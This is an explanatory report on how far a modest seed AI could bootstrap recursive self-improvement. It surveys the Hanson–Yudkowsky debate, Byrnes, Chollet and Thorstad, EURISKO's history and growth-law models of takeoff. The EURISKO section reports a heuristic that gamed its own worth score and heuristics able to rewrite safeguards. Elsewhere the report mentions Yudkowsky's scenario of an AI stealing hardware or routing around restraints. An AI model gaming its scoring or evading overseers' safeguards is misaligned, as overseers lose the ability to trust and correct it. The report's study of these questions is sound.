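# How far could a modest seed system bootstrap recursive self-improvement?

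## What is a seed system, and what does recursive self-improvement mean?

A seed system is an artificial intelligence (AI) that becomes more capable mainly by improving itself or building its successor. It relies on recursive self-improvement, a process in which each improvement raises the system's capacity to make the next one. If a small program on ordinary hardware is enough to start this process, very capable AI could come from almost anywhere. Only a handful of organisations could start it if it requires a system that is already strong, along with a large data centre and many engineers.

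### From Good's machine to the seed

The argument goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses every human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

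Good's argument depends mostly on its last step, but he gave no reason why each machine should improve on its predecessor by as much as the predecessor improved on the one before. The philosopher David Chalmers later named this missing premise the proportionality thesis. As Yudkowsky (2013) quotes it in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, an increase in a system's intelligence must yield an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that an explosion need not follow if ideas get harder to find or some other input runs short. In Hall's example, humans can, given enough time, build an artificial mind equal to their own. That mind could build another equal to itself, and the chain could continue forever without any gain in intelligence.

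Good's argument also starts from a powerful machine, one that already outdoes everyone and that Good expected to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". The idea of starting with a less capable system that improves itself came into the discussion with the term "seed AI", which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed to have invented. In an online message headed *Re: AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) described an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and the architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, then uses the new intelligence to do so again. The loop runs until it reaches the limits of the available hardware, or until the AI can build its own infrastructure with nanotechnology.

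Accounts of seed AI are vague about how intelligent the seed must be, and they differ. An entry on LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of this discussion, describes a seed with "a minimal intelligence" that grows to human level and beyond over many iterations. Yudkowsky's 2007 definition, reproduced in *Lossy self-improvement*, a 2026 Interconnects essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, requires more. Under that definition, seed AI is not a way of "bootstrapping from an unintelligent core", and it becomes useful only once there is some intelligence to use.

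The picture of a program editing its source code is also dated. Today's leading systems get most of their ability from their weights, billions of numbers set by training rather than written by hand. A model cannot revise its weights the way a programmer revises code, and another LessWrong entry lists neural networks among the designs for which self-improvement would be harder. The definition above includes building a successor because a language model can also improve on itself by writing the training program for a better model.

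### What counts as a modest start

"Modest" covers three separate things: weak initial ability, little computing power (compute), and little access to outside data or help. Outside help includes human engineers, human feedback and the output of other AI models.

A system can be poor in one of these and rich in another. Turing proposed in 1950 to program a child's mind with "rather little mechanism" and then educate it, so the system would start with modest ability but get plenty of outside help. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) treats this proposal as an early ancestor of seed AI. A downloaded language model on a single graphics chip has little compute of its own, but its abilities come from somebody else's very large training run. "Zero-data" methods, where a model invents its own problems and learns from solving them,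 also rely on earlier training. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) describes them as starting from nothing but a base model, but a base model has already been trained on an enormous amount of human writing.

The question is whether a system weak in one or more of these respects can start a loop of improvement in which most gains come from the system itself, and whether that loop would make it much more capable.

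Deciding whether improvement comes "mainly from itself" requires separating the system's contributions from its owner's. If the owner doubles the hardware and the system's scores rise, the credit belongs to the owner. Yampolskiy sensibly counts engineering a faster type of memory as self-improvement, but not purchasing more memory, since that makes the system no better at improving itself. Yudkowsky groups the two kinds of gain together in his fastest scenario, where the AI either rewrites its software or buys (or steals) access to vastly more hardware. For a seed that is short of compute, these are very different achievements, and only the software route shows what self-modification can do with the machine it has.

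How far a system improves itself is a matter of degree. A program that triples its score on one test and then stalls well behind the best systems elsewhere has improved itself, but not far.

### Getting better, getting better at improving, and compounding

A program can get better at a task while the part that does the improving stays the same. A genetic algorithm, for example, generates many variants of a design, scores them, keeps the best and repeats. After a thousand rounds the design may be excellent, but the search procedure is still the one the programmer wrote.

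The improver is the part of a system that proposes, tests and adopts changes, and the system gets better at improving when that part gets stronger. *When AI builds itself* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a test that comes close to measuring this. Each new Claude model receives code that trains a small AI model, and has to make that code run as fast as possible while it still passes the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. So the improver got much stronger, at least at one clearly specified job. But Anthropic's staff, not Opus 4, directed the development of Mythos Preview, with a great deal of outside compute, and the test cannot separate their contribution from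 Claude's.

Gains compound when each one improves the improver enough to keep further gains coming. Yampolskiy gives a good example of an improver whose gains don't compound. An optimising compiler, a program that translates source code into faster machine instructions, can be applied to its own source code. As an illustration, the first pass might make the compiler 20% more efficient, the second 3%, and after a few more the gain is zero, for a total of roughly 24%. If every pass had delivered 20%, ten passes would have made it about six times as efficient. The gains stop because the faster compiler still applies the same optimisations, which it has already used on its own code.

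Definitions of recursive self-improvement often include a claim about the size of the gains. According to LessWrong, once an agent can improve its ability to improve itself, each step yields "exponentially more improvements" than the last, but the compiler is a counterexample. Yampolskiy makes compounding part of the definition, so that a truly recursive system is "theorized not to be subject to diminishing returns". Nobody could then observe recursive self-improvement with diminishing returns, because a system that had them would not qualify. It seems better to leave the size of the gains out of the definition and find out how large they are.

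### How current systems learn

Most leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on numerical weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce a measure of error called the loss. A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word or word fragment across a huge body of text.

Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks in an environment, such as a coding workspace or a game, and receives a score for each attempt. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. People can do the scoring, but they are slow and expensive. A verifiable reward is a score that a program can compute, such as whether code passes its tests or whether a proof is valid. These rewards matter a lot to a seed system with little outside help, because they don't require a human judge. In a survey of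 1,250 papers, Chen and colleagues found that self-training works where answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, and degrades where they can't.

How much a system gains from such practice depends on transfer, which is how much training on one task raises ability in others. It also depends on sample efficiency, which is how little data or experience it needs to reach a given level of ability.

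Running a finished model without changing its weights is called inference. A scaffold turns a model that someone runs once, on one question, into an agent. It consists of the code, prompts and tools that let the model act, observe the result and continue until the job is done.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish three uses of compute in recursive self-improvement. Training compute adjusts a model's weights. Inference compute runs the model, including any copies that are working on research. Experimental compute is used for trial runs that separate good research ideas from bad ones. In a small system, all three share the same few chips, so testing ideas leaves less time for training.

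Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If a new method reaches the same score with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. A reduction that large would shorten a week-long run to about a quarter of an hour. A seed system with fixed hardware would have to rely on this kind of gain. GPT-2 is small by current standards, though, and a method that helps at one scale may help more or less at another.

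### What a system can change

A system can work on itself at several depths. The times below are rough orders of magnitude, and most grow with model size.

| What changes | Example | Time for one round | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | The Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code | Minutes to hours | Chen and colleagues |
| Training data | STaR, in which a model trains on reasoning it wrote itself | Hours to days | Chen and colleagues |
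| Weights | Self-play, in which a model sets itself tasks and trains on the results | Hours for a small model, weeks or months for a large one | Chen and colleagues |
| Training algorithm | Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, in which agents run experiments to lower a model's loss | Minutes for a small trial, weeks or more to confirm at full scale | Interconnects |
| Chips | A system that engineers a faster type of memory (hypothetical) | Years | Yampolskiy |

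Changes to the scaffold take little time or compute, and they accumulate from one task to the next, but they leave the underlying model the same. Changes to the weights alter the model itself but require training compute. A better chip speeds up everything that runs on it, but making one requires a factory, which puts it out of reach of any system that is modest in the sense used here. Yudkowsky's fast scenario depends on this difference, because the AI in it reinvests its gains on short timescales, "without the need to build new chip factories first".

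The time each round takes, or generation time, can matter as much as the size of the gain. An improvement of 1% a day, sustained for a year, would multiply performance nearly 38 times. Chips that doubled in performance every two years would need more than ten years to improve that much. But the compiler example suggests that sustaining the 1% is the hard part.

### Three meanings of one term

People who argue about whether recursive self-improvement has begun often mean different things by the term. In a note, two researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sort uses of the term into three groups.

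Some writers use "recursive self-improvement" for any contribution AI makes to AI development. Willison (2026) glosses the term as "when AI systems help train their successors". Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) suggests that the process may already be under way in this sense, since AI has played a part in AI design for years. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports a similar usage by OpenAI, in which AI helps develop more capable AI while humans set priorities and assess results. This definition is weak because it excludes very little. Cunningham and colleagues note that almost any technology since the dawn of humanity has contributed to its own improvement.

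Others reserve the term for faster-than-exponential growth, in which the yearly percentage gain keeps rising. In Interconnects, Lambert sets three conditions: the loop is closed, each model brings bigger improvements than the one before, and the process loses no efficiency as it runs. Lambert expects friction to keep these conditions from holding and proposes calling the result "lossy self-improvement."

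A third group uses the term to mean full automation. Anthropic uses it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and says "we are not there yet". Fortune (2026) uses a weaker definition, in which the system needs "little human intervention". *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Jack Clark distinguishes a "maximalist" version, in which an AI designs its successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which the laboratories' productivity speeds up and compounds.

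Whether the evidence shows recursive self-improvement depends on which meaning is used. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, which is enough to meet the loosest meaning but doesn't show whether either of the other two has been met. Full automation also doesn't guarantee acceleration. Progress at a laboratory with no humans would still slow down if new ideas became harder to find faster than its AI researchers became better at finding them. Progress could also speed up for quite a while without full automation, with people still choosing the problems.

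In this report, recursive self-improvement means a process in which each improvement raises the system's capacity to make the next one. A process can qualify even if the gains shrink or people are still involved. Self-sustaining acceleration means growth that speeds up with no increase in outside inputs such as human labour or compute. A seed system could achieve recursive self-improvement without reaching self-sustaining acceleration.

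## Why have some expected a small system to take off, and why do others doubt it?

Between about 2001 and 2008, Yudkowsky argued that a small team could build a seed AI that would improve itself until it surpassed everyone else. The economist Robin Hanson thought this very unlikely, and the two debated it in blog posts in late 2008. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky was a research fellow, later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

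### The case for a small start

Yudkowsky's case depends on the claim that general intelligence comes from a few insights into how to design a mind. If so, the right design matters more than a lot of money or hardware. A small group could find those insights first, and its program could then look for similar insights into its own design.

Yudkowsky's best-known evidence is the difference between humans and chimpanzees. The two lineages separated roughly six million years ago, which left little time for complicated new machinery to evolve. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has the same main parts. Yet humans have walked on the Moon, while chimpanzees use simple tools such as stones for cracking nuts. He concluded that a small change in design can produce an enormous change in ability, so an AI project might cross a similar gap after a few improvements.

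Comparing humans with chimpanzees doesn't isolate the effect of brain design, because the human brain is also three times the size and so has much more hardware. And people 50,000 years ago had brains much like ours but no rockets. Most of the visible gap came later, as each generation passed on what it had learned. A defender can answer that chimpanzees raised in human homes have access to the same culture and pick up very little of it, so the brain must already have some ability that makes this learning possible. Both points seem right. Together they suggest that culture can accumulate only above some threshold of ability, but they don't show that one mind could advance rapidly by itself.

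Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, defends a newer version of the idea that a small system could take off. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) admits that most of his colleagues regard the old scenario as extremely unlikely or already refuted. He expects large language models to stall and a different, brain-like learning algorithm to replace them. His evidence is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which he takes to be more or less one learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units. Its design has to fit in the small human genome, and people invented farming, science and computers without any change to that design. Byrnes therefore argues that there is a fairly simple recipe for general intelligence that nobody has found yet.

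Byrnes thinks this algorithm could run at human level and human speed on about one consumer graphics card. In an earlier post, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he estimates that 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spikes pass through the brain's synapses each second. He takes 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations per second as a conservative upper bound on what a program would need. An RTX 4090, a gaming card, performs about 8.3 × 10¹³ operations per second.

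A commenter objected that graphics chips run neural circuits very differently from brains. For example, a brain stores the strength of each connection at the connection itself, while a chip has to fetch it from memory. Storing 10¹⁴ connections at one byte each would take 100 terabytes, roughly 4,000 times the card's 24 gigabytes. Byrnes can reply that a program only has to do the brain's job, without copying every synapse. That may be true, but the spike count isn't enough to establish it, because it gives an upper limit only on the arithmetic, not on the memory.

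Byrnes also guesses that one such card would be enough to train a system from scratch, with a thousandth of the compute developers were using for language models in 2022. This assumes an algorithm that learns about as efficiently as a person, which does not exist yet. He expects superintelligence at most about two years after the first impressive results, with perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of further research in between. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could then train such a system.

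Recursive self-improvement plays little part in Byrnes's scenario. He says the critical stage has already passed by the time an AI can do excellent AI research, and self-improvement only shortens what remains. His system becomes very capable on little hardware because people have given it a very good algorithm. If he is right, modest compute is no obstacle, but we still wouldn't know whether a system with modest *ability* could find the algorithm itself.

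### The case against

Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, whose tools are all useful for improving one another. The company keeps its improvements secret and repeats the cycle until it can enter and dominate most industries. He then asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case Hanson knew of was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had seen early what computers could do, and his team was skilled, but their tools did not make them radically productive, even at improving tools. In the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. Hanson doubts that seeing modern software would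 have changed much, because good tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

He thinks the same holds for minds. In his view, ability consists mostly of many separate pieces of knowledge and skill, and firms get most of theirs by trading with and copying one another. An AI project that worked alone would have to produce for itself what others get from one another.

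Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was not recursive enough. In his view, the outcome depends on how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work, which explains why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't. A better computer mouse left Engelbart with the same brain, whereas an AI that improves its own design does the next round of work with a better mind. This difference is real, but a tight loop isn't enough, since a compiler that optimises its own code has one and its gains soon run out.

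Hanson's argument is also weaker against a seed that can read the internet or download other people's models, because it can take part in the exchange. The argument is strongest against a seed with little outside data or help.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that a strong system would arrive suddenly. In *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), he reasons that because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, somebody will build a slightly worse general AI first. He also assumes that a slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would already transform the economy and military power, so the strongest systems will appear in a world that AI has changed. He expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

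A small seed would therefore have to compete with larger projects. Those projects would probably have found most of the easy improvements already, so the seed could improve and still stay behind. Christiano also argues, in answer to the chimpanzee argument, that chimpanzees have so little skill with technology because evolution wasn't selecting them for it. Engineers, however, want useful AI at every step, and they will build and sell the intermediate versions.

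Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where there is a lot of money to be made, but he points to simple ideas that people could have had years earlier, such as wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin. He also can't think of an obstacle that would let a new kind of AI do impressive things but keep it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. For language models, the obstacles have included data and compute. Byrnes expects a brain-like algorithm to need much less of both, so his answer to Christiano depends on the properties of an algorithm nobody has seen.

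Byrnes also considers the objection that language models will find the new algorithm before people do. He expects them to remain everyday research aids, like search engines, but isn't sure he would care if he were wrong, because he worries about what happens after the discovery. Being wrong would matter a good deal for a small seed, because if language models can look for a better learning algorithm, the large laboratories can put far more of them to work.

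François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, objected to the idea that a machine can have intelligence by itself. He argued in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" that a brain is one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. In his view, most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in civilisation, and people are currently held back more by their environment than by their brains. He concluded that a better brain in the same surroundings would gain much less than one might expect. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* reproduces the essay's summary.

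Chollet also makes an empirical argument, quoted in Mind Matters (2018), that billions of human brains have come and gone and none has designed an intelligence greater than its own. That number overstates the evidence, because nearly all of those people lived before computers and very few ever tried. The argument also concerns only a single brain working alone for one lifetime, while an AI could run many copies of itself and keep what each one learned.

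Yudkowsky answered Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Others responded to Chollet's premise that no intelligence is truly general. One reply, in a forum discussion titled *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, grants that no mind could cope with a completely random universe, but argues that an AI would only have to outperform humans in this one, which is orderly. Chollet's point about culture is harder to answer. Byrnes notes that children who grow up without a grammatical language create one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did, so brains can supply some of the culture they need. But those children had one another, so Chollet's argument still has force against a seed with nobody to learn from and little to experiment on.

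In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024), the philosopher David Thorstad questions the claim that the intelligence of self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds that of people by orders of magnitude. Growth often accelerates for a while, but it rarely keeps doing so. In a famous model from 1960, for example, world population reached infinity by 2026. Thorstad therefore thinks that anyone who predicts sustained acceleration needs very strong evidence.

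He gives several reasons to expect a slowdown. Good ideas get harder to find. For example, a billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. He argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems themselves. Bottlenecks also limit how much a process can speed up. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of it without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. Energy, money and physics limit hardware improvements too.

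Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. Exponential growth in compute brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding. The choice of scale explains part of this. Chess ratings are logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying the stronger player's odds of winning by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds.

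The most detailed growth argument he examines comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom writes the speed of improvement as a fraction:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much effort each further unit of intelligence takes. Suppose the system does the work itself, so that optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence, *I*. With constant recalcitrance, intelligence grows exponentially. To get an explosion, Bostrom also assumes that recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*. Intelligence then grows at a rate proportional to *I*² and reaches infinity in a finite time.

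Bostrom cites Moore's law, the regular doubling of hardware capacity, as evidence that recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving a system, was falling. He assumes that the effort behind the doubling stayed roughly constant, but it grew. Thorstad cites economists who found that keeping Moore's law going took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971, so hardware was getting harder to improve. Bostrom also raises the possibility that superintelligence is a single software insight away, in which case one programmer in a basement could set off the intelligence explosion. Thorstad accepts that this is possible but says Bostrom gives no evidence for it.

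Byrnes's view comes closest to answering Thorstad. Byrnes thinks recalcitrance is high today because the field is using the wrong kind of algorithm, and that it will be low once somebody finds the right one. At most, that would allow one long stretch of easy progress, which is less than the sustained acceleration Thorstad argues against. But a small seed might not need more than that. Thorstad himself says that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. His argument doesn't rule out a weak system improving to the level of a good human engineer, which would be a large gain.

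### AM and EURISKO

Hanson and Yudkowsky also argued about a real program that wrote new rules for itself in the early 1980s. It grew out of AM, the Automated Mathematician, which Douglas Lenat wrote for his doctorate at Stanford.

*Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that Lenat started AM with 115 concepts from set theory and a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb. AM combined and modified the concepts, and kept the results that scored well on built-in measures of interest. It arrived at the natural numbers, then at addition and multiplication. One heuristic was to study the inverse of an interesting operation, which led AM from multiplication to divisors. Another was to look for extreme cases, which led it to numbers with only two divisors, the primes.

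After AM had made about 200 discoveries, the share of its new concepts that were any good fell from 62.5% to less than 10%, and it started defining things like numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat concluded that heuristics he had written for sets were poor guides to arithmetic. AM had no way to create new heuristics.

EURISKO was his attempt to fix this. It stored each heuristic in the same format as any other concept, so that heuristics could work on heuristics. *A Program That Learns New Heuristics and Domain Concepts* (Lenat, 1983) describes what happened to one called H12. H12 had often succeeded, so a general rule recommended trying to generalise it. Another heuristic did so by changing an AND to an OR in the test for when H12 might be relevant. The new version passed the test much more often but was useful no more often than before. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several heuristics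 that would have prevented the mistake, including one against replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions. It tried them out and made that one permanent. This is a small example of recursive self-improvement, since the program had become slightly better at making heuristics.

The best-known result came from Traveller, a war game in which players have a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat added 146 concepts about the game by hand and supplied what looked like a good starting fleet. EURISKO simulated battles, compared the winning fleet with the losing one, and wrote rules that favoured the winner's design. After about 10,000 battles and 1,300 hours of computing, it had a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons. Most human players brought about twenty ships with one enormous gun each. Lenat won the 1981 national tournament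 with EURISKO's fleet. The organisers changed the rules, and he won again in 1982 with a very different fleet. A general heuristic from the first year, to choose designs just short of extreme, helped produce it.

Lenat went through EURISKO's output about every twelve hours of machine time, removing heuristics he thought were bad and rewarding ones he liked. He credited himself with about 60% of the win and EURISKO with about 40%, and said neither could have won alone. Many of EURISKO's discoveries were loopholes in the rules. For example, the first hit to a ship's crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, which left 100 after the first hit.

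Results elsewhere were mixed. In microchip design, EURISKO found a compact device that computes two logic functions at once. In mathematics, it ran for 500 hours and produced 200 interesting concepts and 11 valuable heuristics, but no powerful ones specific to set theory or number theory.

The most telling result for a seed system is that EURISKO failed to improve its own control code, the part that chooses what to work on and how. Lenat had let the program change this code, but the changes "always resulted in bugs". EURISKO also changed how it scored itself. One new heuristic, H59, climbed almost to the highest possible worth by adding its own name to the list of discoverers of any valuable conjecture. Since the heuristics could rewrite any safeguard he added, Lenat had to put a small part of the code beyond their reach, so the core of the improver remained his work.

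In 1983, Lenat attributed all this to notation. AM worked by making small changes to short pieces of code in LISP, a programming language with close ties to mathematics. The definition of a set of sets, for example, was about two lines long, and changing "set" to "list" in it gave another sensible concept. As AM's definitions grew to half a page, small changes stopped producing anything useful. The problem was worse for heuristics, where a single condition could run to more than a page. Lenat split the heuristics into many small labelled parts, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3, and useful changes became common again. But new subjects needed new kinds of parts, about one for every seven heuristics the program found.

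Ken Haase, who partly rebuilt both programs at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found another fault. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) argues that a discovery program can keep going only if it can use its new concepts as raw material for the next ones. The heuristic that took AM from sets to numbers did not meet this condition. It could recognise only a fixed handful of patterns, none of which fitted its own output, and it worked only once. Lenat himself had named the resulting concept "Numbers".

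Lenat came to put more weight on knowledge. EURISKO needed many new concepts and starting heuristics for every subject, according to LessWrong's entry on the program, and somebody had to type them in. In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat calls the lack of a broad store of common-sense knowledge the major bottleneck to automated learning. He spent the following decades building such a store by hand, in a project called Cyc.

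Few people tested these explanations against one another. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure for AI because nobody had done the follow-up studies. For decades, other researchers didn't have the source code. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* reports that the code turned up in public archives after Lenat's death in 2023, so somebody could now do those studies.

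Hanson accepted Lenat's conclusion that the programs had run out of knowledge, which fits his view that ability is mostly content. Yudkowsky thought EURISKO was not intelligent enough to keep improving itself, because it made changes by mutation and simple rules, without a programmer's understanding of what they would do. Lenat had to enter concepts for each subject, which supports Hanson, but he also blamed the failed changes to the control code partly on "an inadequate mastery of programming", which supports Yudkowsky. Even a small language model now has far more general knowledge and programming skill than EURISKO had, though it acquired both through training that someone else carried out.

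### What the two sides disagree about

Much of this disagreement is about facts that people could check, at least in part:

- Does ability come from a few large insights or from thousands of small ones?
- As a system improves, does it get better at finding improvements faster than they get harder to find?
- How capable must a program be before its changes to its own improver do more good than harm?
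- Does skill in one subject carry over to others, or does each subject need its own stock of knowledge?
- How much compute and outside experience would the best possible learning algorithm need to reach human level?
- Would larger projects already have found whatever a small system could discover?

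## When do self-made gains compound, and when do they die out?

Suppose a system's first change to itself makes it 10% better, and each later change brings 0.6 times as much as the one before. The gains are 10%, 6%, 3.6% and so on, and however long the system continues, they add up to no more than 10 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 25%. (If each percentage applies to the already improved system, the total is about 27%.) The first five changes bring 23 of those 25 points. The optimising compiler, which gained 20% and then 3%, has a ratio of 0.15. With a ratio of exactly 1, every change brings another 10% and the total has no limit, and with a ratio above 1, each gain is bigger than the last.

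### The comparison with a chain reaction

Yudkowsky explains this ratio with a nuclear chain reaction. A uranium atom releases neutrons when it splits, and those neutrons can split other atoms. The key number, *k*, is how many new neutrons one neutron leads to on average.

In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team built a pile of uranium and graphite bricks at the University of Chicago. Rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, held *k* below 1. The team pulled one rod out a few inches at a time, and each time the neutron level rose and then settled. After the last pull, *k* was 1.0006. The level then doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later.

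Before the last pull, the level settled because each stray neutron had only a limited number of descendants. A self-improving system with a ratio below 1 would behave the same way if people kept working on it. With a ratio of 0.6, each improvement the engineers make eventually produces two and a half times its own gain, but progress stops soon after the engineers do.

Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes, each with an argument behind it:

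- **Fizzle (*k* below 1).** Many problems need exponentially more computing for each further step. If *w* units of work bring an improvement of log(*w*), reinvesting that improvement brings the total to only log(*w* + log(*w*)). For *w* = 1,000, that is a rise from 6.908 to 6.915.
- **Combustion (*k* slightly above 1).** The world economy is full of intelligent people who reinvest what they produce, and for decades it has grown roughly exponentially, without exploding.
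- **Explosion (*k* well above 1).** Human ancestors became much more intelligent without needing exponentially more evolution for each step. People also never had a way to put their discoveries back into better brains, and an AI would.

He also points out that the comparison is limited, because an intelligent system, unlike uranium bricks held in check by a cadmium rod, can look for a way around whatever is holding it back.

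A single fixed *k* is probably too simple. *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML*, a post that applies the comparison to machine learning, notes that the returns on intelligence probably depend on how intelligent the system already is. They also depend on its surroundings. In tic-tac-toe, for example, extra intelligence does not help once a player knows how to avoid losing.

### The growth law

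Economists often describe this kind of feedback with one equation:

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*ʳ

Here *A* is a measure of ability, and the left-hand side is how fast it is rising. The constant *k* sets the overall speed and has nothing to do with neutrons. The exponent *r* is the feedback strength, or how much a proportional gain in ability raises the rate of further gains.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* how growth depends on *r*. Growth is linear when *r* is 0 and exponential when it is 1. Above 1, growth follows a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a definite date, called a singularity.

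Doubling times may be easier to compare. Under this law, each doubling takes 2¹⁻ʳ times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes a year. Ten doublings make the system about a thousand times better.

| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Twice as long | 1,023 years | Straight line |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as long | 75 years | Quadratic |
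| 1 | Equally long | 10 years | Exponential |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times as long | 3.3 years | Infinite after 3.4 years |
| 2 | Half as long | Just under 2 years | Infinite after 2 years |

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects ability to become infinite. The usual view is that a hyperbola might describe a long stretch of progress well, until progress reaches some limit that the equation leaves out.

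Under the growth law, an *r* between 0 and 1 means that progress slows but never stops, whereas in the sum at the start, a ratio below 1 meant that the gains ran out at 25%. With *r* = 0.5 and rounds of equal length, a 10% gain is followed by one of about 9.5%, and the gains then shrink more and more slowly. For a gain to drop from 10% to 6% in one round, *r* would have to be about −4.4.

Gains can "die out" by shrinking while the total keeps rising, or by stopping once the total reaches a fixed level. Ord points out that diminishing returns can't stop growth in this model, but only because of the equation economists chose. Under other equations, the total can easily level off.

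### When AI does the research

The economist Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, objected to models in which growth depended on the scale of research, because the records of industrial economies didn't fit them. His alternative, in the form Ord gives it, is:

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

In Jones's setting, *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β is above 0, because ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones.

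If the number of researchers, *L*, stays the same, *r* is 1 − β, which is below 1, so even exponential growth is impossible. Steady growth requires more and more researchers. In the long run, technology grows at λ/β times the growth rate of their number, and in Jones's model the extra researchers come from a growing population.

AI could provide the researchers instead. Ord follows Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, and supposes that an AI can already do research as well as a person. *A* now stands for how efficiently the AI uses its compute. If *C* is the amount of compute available for running it, the number of AI researchers is:

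*L* = *C* × *A*

Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(1 + λ − β)

So *r* = 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β. Doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, which speeds up discovery by a factor of 2^λ. It also uses up some of the easy ideas, which slows percentage growth by a factor of 2^β. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.3, for example, *r* is 1.2 and growth accelerates. If β is 0.8 instead, *r* is 0.7 and growth slows.

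Compute appears only in the constant at the front, so in this model a shortage of compute slows a seed system down but doesn't change *r*. But with λ = 0.5, a system with a ten-thousandth of a data centre's compute is a hundred times slower, so it would take a century to make the progress the data centre makes in a year.

The model is much less useful for studying a shortage of ability, because it starts with an AI that is already as good at research as a person. Ord says it describes an explosion in efficiency, or in labour, rather than in intelligence. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making the system more intelligent.

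Using the exponent λ also means assuming that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. The economist Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over, and some of those steps have to wait for others.

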